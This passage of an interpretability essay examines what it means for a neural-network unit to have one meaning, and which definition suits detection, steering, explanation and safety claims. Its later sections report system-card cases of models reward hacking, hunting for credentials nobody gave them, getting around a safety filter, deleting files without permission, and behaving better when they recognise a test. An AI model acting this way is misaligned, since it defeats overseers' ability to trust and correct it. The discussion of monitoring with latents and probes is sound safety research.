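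Under these conditions, a unit that is either on or off and fires for both cat faces and car fronts can't pass the test for *cat*. A researcher can't remove its information about cats and keep its information about cars, because turning it off changes the predictions of probes for both. The unit on its own can pass only for *cat or car*, but a whole layer could pass for *cat* and for *car* separately if other units in it distinguish the two.

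### Two functions or one

Suppose that a unit fires on two kinds of input, A and B. The change in its weights at each step of training divides into two parts:

Δ**w** = −η (Σ_A g **x** + Σ_B g **x**)

Researchers with the training data and some saved intermediate versions of the network could check what the unit's responses to A and to B each contributed by turning the unit off on examples of each and seeing whether the loss rose. If firing helped on A but did harm on B, the B firings are errors. If it helped on A but made no difference on B, the B firings are a side effect, like the thump of a heart. If it helped on both, neither set of firings is an error. This standard of correctness doesn't depend on what a teacher had in mind, although in a classifier like InceptionV1 it still depends on labels that people chose.

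The training history doesn't show whether a unit that helped on both A and B has two functions or the single function of detecting "A or B". The same sum also divides into tabbies and all other inputs, or into pictures taken on Mondays and pictures taken on other days.

Biologists also have to decide whether a trait has one function or two. Feathers keep a bird warm and help it fly, which we count as two functions because warmth and flight benefit the bird in different ways. A heart sends blood to the head and to the feet, but we count that as one function. This suggests looking at how later layers use the unit, since they play a role like that of Millikan's consumers. If they treat A and B alike, the unit has one broad function, and if they treat them differently, it has two. This is a proposal rather than an established test.

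To measure how the network treats a unit, a researcher could run the network with the unit on and off and record the change in a later layer or in the output. The unit adds its activation times a fixed weight to each sum in the next layer, whatever the input, so differences in treatment can appear only after those sums pass through a nonlinearity such as a ReLU.

Take a unit *u* that fires for cats and cars, and a unit *v* that fires for metal objects. Later neurons compute

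cat = ReLU(*u* − *v*)  car = ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1)

| Picture | *u* | *v* | Cat | Car | Cat and car with *u* off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Kettle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

*u* raises the cat score by 1 when the input is a cat and the car score by 1 when the input is a car, leaving the other score unchanged. These effects, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0, so *u* has two functions. A unit that fires for both left-facing and right-facing dog heads and feeds only a "dog" neuron has one function, because its effect is the same for both, with a similarity of 1. The single neuron in Bricken and colleagues' toy model, which fires for both A and B, also has one function, because nothing after it can distinguish them.

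The network for comparing shapes shows that this isn't enough. We can treat the sum of its first two neurons as one unit, which is on when the shapes differ. Turning the unit off changes the answer from "no" to "yes" if the faces match, and from "yes" to "no" if the faces differ. Later layers respond to the unit in opposite ways in the two cases, but it has one function, which is to indicate that the shapes differ.

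What separates this case from the cats and cars is how the inputs activate the unit. The faces have no influence on it, whereas cats and cars reach *u* by different routes through the earlier layers. The test therefore needs both comparisons:

| | Same effect on later layers | Different effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Same route to the unit** | One function | One function, used in different ways (shapes differ) |
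| **Different routes** | One broad function (dog heads) | Two functions (cats and cars) |

Many real units will fall between these cases. A unit for cats might respond to tabbies partly through a stripe detector, and later layers might combine the unit with that same detector to tell tabbies from Siamese cats. If the unit raises the scores for *tabby* and *Siamese* by 2 and 1 on a tabby, and by 1 and 2 on a Siamese, the cosine similarity of these effects is 0.8. This resembles what linguists call polysemy, whereas a value near 0 would resemble homonymy and a value near 1 would resemble generality. To count a unit's meanings, a researcher still has to choose a cutoff and a layer at which to measure the effects. The layer matters because a network that only has to tell cats from cars may treat all cats alike by its final layer.

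The number of functions a unit has can also change during training. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so some philosophers derive functions only from recent selection. Early in training, a unit may respond to both cats and cars, and later layers may treat the two alike because no other unit yet distinguishes them. If another unit learns to distinguish them and later layers start treating them differently, the first unit will go from one function to two, even if its own weights never change.

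## Which definition each interpretability claim needs

The four definitions give these verdicts on six units:

| Unit | Similar inputs | One human concept | One separate direction | One causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-car neuron | no | no | probably not | probably not |
| Arabic-script latent | yes, judged by script | yes, though it misses some Arabic | doubtful | depends on the grain |
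| Unit for the word "bank" | depends on the encoder | yes for the word, no for either sense | possibly | yes, if later layers use the word |
| Loop counter | no | no | possibly | yes |
| Latents for "the" and "whose" | yes, each | yes, each | no | perhaps one role between them |
| Units for "dog" and "greyhound" | yes, "greyhound" more so | yes, each | depends on the dictionary | depends on the task |

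Several of these verdicts are judgments rather than measurements, and the loop counter and the two dog units are hypothetical. Only the cat-and-car neuron does badly under every definition, which may be why it is a popular example.

The Arabic-script latent may not be a separate feature, since a second latent covers the prefix "al-". The first latent has one causal role if dividing it into Arabic, Farsi and Urdu would not help explain what later layers do.

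Whether the inputs that activate the "bank" unit count as similar depends on how much text the encoder compares. Passages about loans have little in common with passages about rivers, but both contain the word "bank".

The loop counter fails both definitions based on inputs, because any kind of text could drive it, but it holds one number that the network uses. The latents for "the" and "whose" have the opposite problem. They respond to clearly defined inputs, but their directions are similar and they had nearly the same effect on the one word that Zhang and Wang tested.

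Neither a "dog" unit nor a "greyhound" unit is polysemantic, but a network may not need both. A larger SAE might replace "dog" with units for individual breeds, and a network that only sorts dogs from cats doesn't need "greyhound".

The definitions can disagree about single units like these and still agree on average, as separateness and monosemanticity did in Hu and colleagues' tests.

Researchers usually want a unit to have one meaning because they want to claim something further about the model. These claims have different requirements:

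| Claim | What it requires | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| "This unit warns of X" | The unit fires on most cases of X met in use, and on little else | Human concept |
| "Strengthening this unit produces X" | The unit has predictable effects | Causal role, in part |
| "The network uses this unit to compute Y" | The unit carries one variable at a stated grain | Causal role |
| "The model represents X" | The unit has content that can be wrong | Causal role, plus a standard of correctness |
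| "We checked every feature, so the model is safe" | The list of units is complete and stable | None alone |

### Warning of X

A unit can work as an alarm without having one meaning. The cat-and-car neuron would make a decent cat alarm inside a house, where there are no cars. A unit with one clear meaning can also make a poor alarm. A unit that fires whenever a text is about deception matches a human concept perfectly, but anyone who uses it to catch a model deceiving its users will get false alarms from detective novels.

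Anthropic had to filter out false alarms of this kind when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes one test in which researchers chose SAE latents for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those on which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. They then used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People read the most worrying of the rest. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" had fired while the model searched the computer for files on how its work would be graded.

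An alarm that flags transcripts for human review can work with low precision. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 100,000 transcripts, and the alarm flags 1,000, including all 50. Only 5 percent of the flags are correct, but reviewers read 1,000 transcripts instead of 100,000. Low sensitivity is worse, because nobody reads the transcripts that the alarm misses.

Simpler tools may do the same job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that use SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The ordinary probes used all the activations in one layer of Google's Gemma 2. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. For each task, the researchers chose the probe that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. Adding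 the SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when the training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an *AUC* of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. In a further test of the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on all of them than on English and did not fire on the French at all. The latent may well have one meaning, but that meaning is the English phrase rather than the kind of room.

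Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The latent would presumably be useless for detecting AI writing in texts without this difference.

A latent can also detect a concept well even if its description is bad. One had an AUC of 0.989 on a task about Italy, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone choosing latents by their descriptions would have rejected it.

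One result does favour units that have a meaning of their own. A latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset, but many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On held-out sentences with disputed labels, the single latent did considerably better than an ordinary probe, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. But across all the held-out sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

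Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) also describes monitoring with probes, which ran on every transcript during most of the later stage of training. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking, in which the model had found a finished solution in the project's history and used it. The probe was useful for monitoring even though boredom and reward hacking are different concepts.

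### Steering

*Steering* a model means strengthening or weakening a unit to change what the model writes. Researchers often choose the unit by looking at the inputs that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) found that these inputs are a poor guide, because the latents that detect a concept are rarely the ones that produce it.

They gave each latent two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most strongly promotes, which one can calculate from the model's output weights. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that also appear on this list. To get the *output score*, the researchers strengthened the latent while the model continued the words "In my experience," and found the token on the list that the model then ranked highest. The score is the increase in

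P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among the V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability.

Arad and colleagues gave 6,800 latents from two sizes of Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. Most had at least one score near zero. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both.

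A latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strengthening it a little had no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of the word "hair". At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

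The researchers then dropped latents with low output scores and counted how many words from each remaining latent's list appeared in the steered text. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Part of this rise is almost built in, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes the words on its list. A better test is AxBench, a set of steering tasks on which a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads well and follows the instructions:

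| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered latents with the scores published in AxBench. The filter raised the score by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. The filter also seems to drop a concept from the average whenever it removes that concept's latent. If so, the average may have risen partly because the remaining concepts are easier. The finding that detecting and steering are different jobs comes from the two scores, so it doesn't depend on this comparison.

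Some latents both detect a concept and influence the output, but they are awkward to steer with. Arad and colleagues found that latents with high input scores tend to promote words that often appear next to the concept's own word. Steering with one latent whose token list began with "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", which someone who knew only that the latent detects "contact" would not have predicted.

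More careful statistics on the inputs don't solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined methods that rank latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour, and found across several tasks and steering methods that taking the top-ranked latents was not the best way to choose which to steer with. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking may leave out useful latents that came from splitting the same feature.

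Even a correct label for a latent may not predict whether strengthening or weakening it will make a behaviour more common. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When Anthropic weakened the latent, the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also made the search rarer, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderately strengthening a latent of this kind made bad behaviour more common, but strengthening it further made the behaviour less common.

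Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both a forbidden act and disapproval of it, and that the act may have more influence at low steering strengths and the disapproval more at high ones. Even if this explanation is wrong, a claim about steering should describe the effect at each strength and in each setting of interest, because knowing that a latent means "risky code" isn't enough to predict how the effect varies across them.

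### Explaining a computation

An explanation of how a network computes something has to identify the variable each unit carries and how later layers use it. The causal definition serves this purpose if the researcher states the grain. At a coarse grain, the latent for risky code could carry one variable, "this is risky", which the network uses in both planning and refusing. At a finer grain, the risky act and the disapproval of it might be separate variables. If researchers found two directions that controlled these variables independently, splitting the latent would explain why its effect reverses, and the latent would no longer count as having one role.

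Anthropic's geometric evidence for the disapproval is weak. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, starting with "hateful" and "disgusted", but none of the similarities exceeded 0.13.

An explanation also has to describe what happens when nobody intervenes. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment on whether the model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them as tests. The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. It never did, and more than 80 percent of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

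They then weakened 14 directions that might support this recognition. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". In every case, the model remarked less often on being tested, and weakening some directions led it to take bad actions in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Weakening ten random latents by the same amount produced no bad actions. This is good evidence that some of the chosen directions can affect the model's behaviour, even though the researchers adjusted the strengths to make the effects as visible as possible.

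The intervention results are much weaker evidence about how the model normally decides. The researchers checked whether the activations of four of the latents predicted misbehaviour in an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among transcripts where the model had not mentioned a test, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that they explain a small part of the variation. A researcher who had seen only the interventions could easily have thought the latents played a much larger role.

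The two kinds of evidence agree better in one case from the Mythos Preview tests. Strengthening directions for peaceful and relaxed emotions made an early version of the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The same directions were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar transcripts. Together, the two results support the explanation better than either would alone.

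An explanation may also stop being true as training continues. Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one to see which latents had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the ten that increased most were latents for fake or fictional content. This comparison is easy to interpret only if the latents mean the same thing in both versions. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stage of training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to changes in activation. Claims about a unit's causal role are therefore specific to one version of a model.

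### Saying that a model represents X

A representation of X can be wrong, whereas a detector of X only has to correlate with it. Harding's conditions suit the claim that a unit represents X because they require a case where the activations are wrong and correcting them improves the output. For instance, if a unit represents the user as a doctor, there should be conversations in which the user is not a doctor, but the unit fires anyway and the model answers as it would answer a doctor.

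The recognition of tests may provide real cases of error. Anthropic used a trained tool that describes activations in words to look for signs that Mythos Preview took its situation to be a test. The model showed signs of this, in its activations or its text, in 7.6 percent of its turns in simulated audits. In transcripts from real coding work, the tool found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. If the internal state means "this is a test", those seven are mistakes. If it means "this looks like a test", all seven may be correct. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether the model behaves in those turns as it does in tests. (The tool can also invent details, so some of the errors may belong to the tool and not the model.)

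Finding the right concepts is only part of interpreting a system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from *propositions*, which can be true or false, and propositions from the attitudes a system takes towards them. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if each unit had exactly one meaning, a researcher still wouldn't know which of these the system was representing. A complete proposition could also be something the system treats as true, aims for, or merely supposes. For example, a thermostat's reading and target both represent temperatures, and only their roles in the mechanism show which is which.

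Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos Preview are not equally careful about what an active latent means. In one episode, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired, and the card describes the model as representing the restriction it had ignored as morally wrong. In another episode, latents for policy violation and secrecy were active while the model tried to get around a safety filter. Anthropic concludes only that these latents track the act of getting around a check, not that the model thinks doing so is wrong.

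The cautious reading seems better in both cases. The guilt latent might have activated because the text resembled stories about people covering something up, whether or not the model represented its own action as wrong.

### Declaring a model safe

If researchers had a list of everything a model represents, they could check each entry and perhaps conclude that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues hoped that solving superposition would make this possible. The claim that no entry is dangerous is the most demanding of the five, because it depends on the whole list rather than any one unit.

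The list has to be complete, and current lists aren't. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the larger published SAEs for Gemma 2 reconstructed 71 to 77 percent of the variance in the activations, averaged over six layers. The rest, roughly a quarter, could contain features missing from the list. Even SAEs with better reconstruction could miss rare features, because these contribute so little to the variance. If a feature appears on one token in a million and activations are all of similar size, an SAE could miss it completely and lose only about a millionth of the variance.

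The units have to be stable as well as easy to tell apart. A second SAE trained on the same model should produce the same units, but Leask and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size changes them. The units should also play the same roles in the version of the model that people use as in the version researchers checked, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview makes this doubtful.

The checks would have to be extremely reliable. A reviewer who misjudges one latent in a thousand will make about 65 mistakes in a list of 65,000.

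Even if researchers met all these conditions, units that are harmless on their own could still combine into something harmful, as "kill" and "humans" do. Arad and colleagues studied one latent at a time and say it is an open question how several latents combine or interfere.

A model could also have a dangerous tendency that no unit represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early because of how its many rules work together, although nothing inside it represents that policy. A complete list of what the program represents would not include the tendency, but anyone who watched a few games could notice it. This is a good reason to test a model's behaviour even with a thorough list of what it represents.

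### One definition or several

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues for a single definition based on causal role. One advantage of a single definition is that results become comparable. If one team calls latents monosemantic because their inputs look alike and another because of their effects, readers can't compare the percentages the two teams report.

A single definition also makes it harder for researchers to choose a test after seeing the results. Suppose a meaningless unit has a 10 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A researcher who can pick any of the four could call about a third of meaningless units monosemantic.

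A single verdict on whether a unit is monosemantic would not tell people what they want to know. The latents for "primary" and "hair" might each carry one variable, but calling both monosemantic hides that the first is useful for detecting a word and the second for steering. Even under the causal definition, researchers can reach different verdicts on the same unit, because the definition requires a level of detail that depends on what they want to explain.

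On one view, each claim gets its own definition of "one meaning", so a unit can be monosemantic for one purpose and not for another. Supporters can point to dictionaries, which divide words into senses differently for different readers. They can also argue that a team that wants to use a latent as an alarm shouldn't have to reject a good one because its direction overlaps with another latent's.

If an alarm needs precision and sensitivity, a paper can report those. Calling the unit monosemantic as well adds no information, and it may lead readers to expect that the unit is also good for steering. The label seems unnecessary for monitoring and steering, where the measurements cover everything the claim needs. It is more useful for explanations, because an explanation has to get right whether a unit carries one variable or two, and "monosemantic" is a convenient word for a unit that carries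 one.

### What a paper should state

Either way, readers need to know which test a unit passed. A paper that calls a unit monosemantic should state:

- which unit it is, in which layer and version of the model, and for a latent, the type and size of the SAE
- which definition of "one meaning" the researchers used, and what they want to conclude from it
- the grain, including any other meanings or finer divisions they tried
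- where the test inputs came from, how common the concept is in them, and whether they include weak activations
- for a claim about detection, the precision and sensitivity on the kind of input expected in use, and how well a simple probe does on the same inputs
- for a claim about effects, what happens when the unit is stronger and weaker, over a range of strengths, and what happens with random directions and with a direction fitted to scrambled labels
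- for a claim about representation, at least one case where the unit is wrong, and how the researchers know
- how many units they examined and why they chose this one.

A paper about detection can leave out a latent's effects if it says so. For Kantamneni and colleagues' latent, the main entry could read: "Fires for the English phrase 'living room' (AUC 0.99 on English sentences) but not for the French translation. We make no claim about its effects on the output." This is longer than "a monosemantic living-room latent", but it would warn anyone planning to use the latent on French text.
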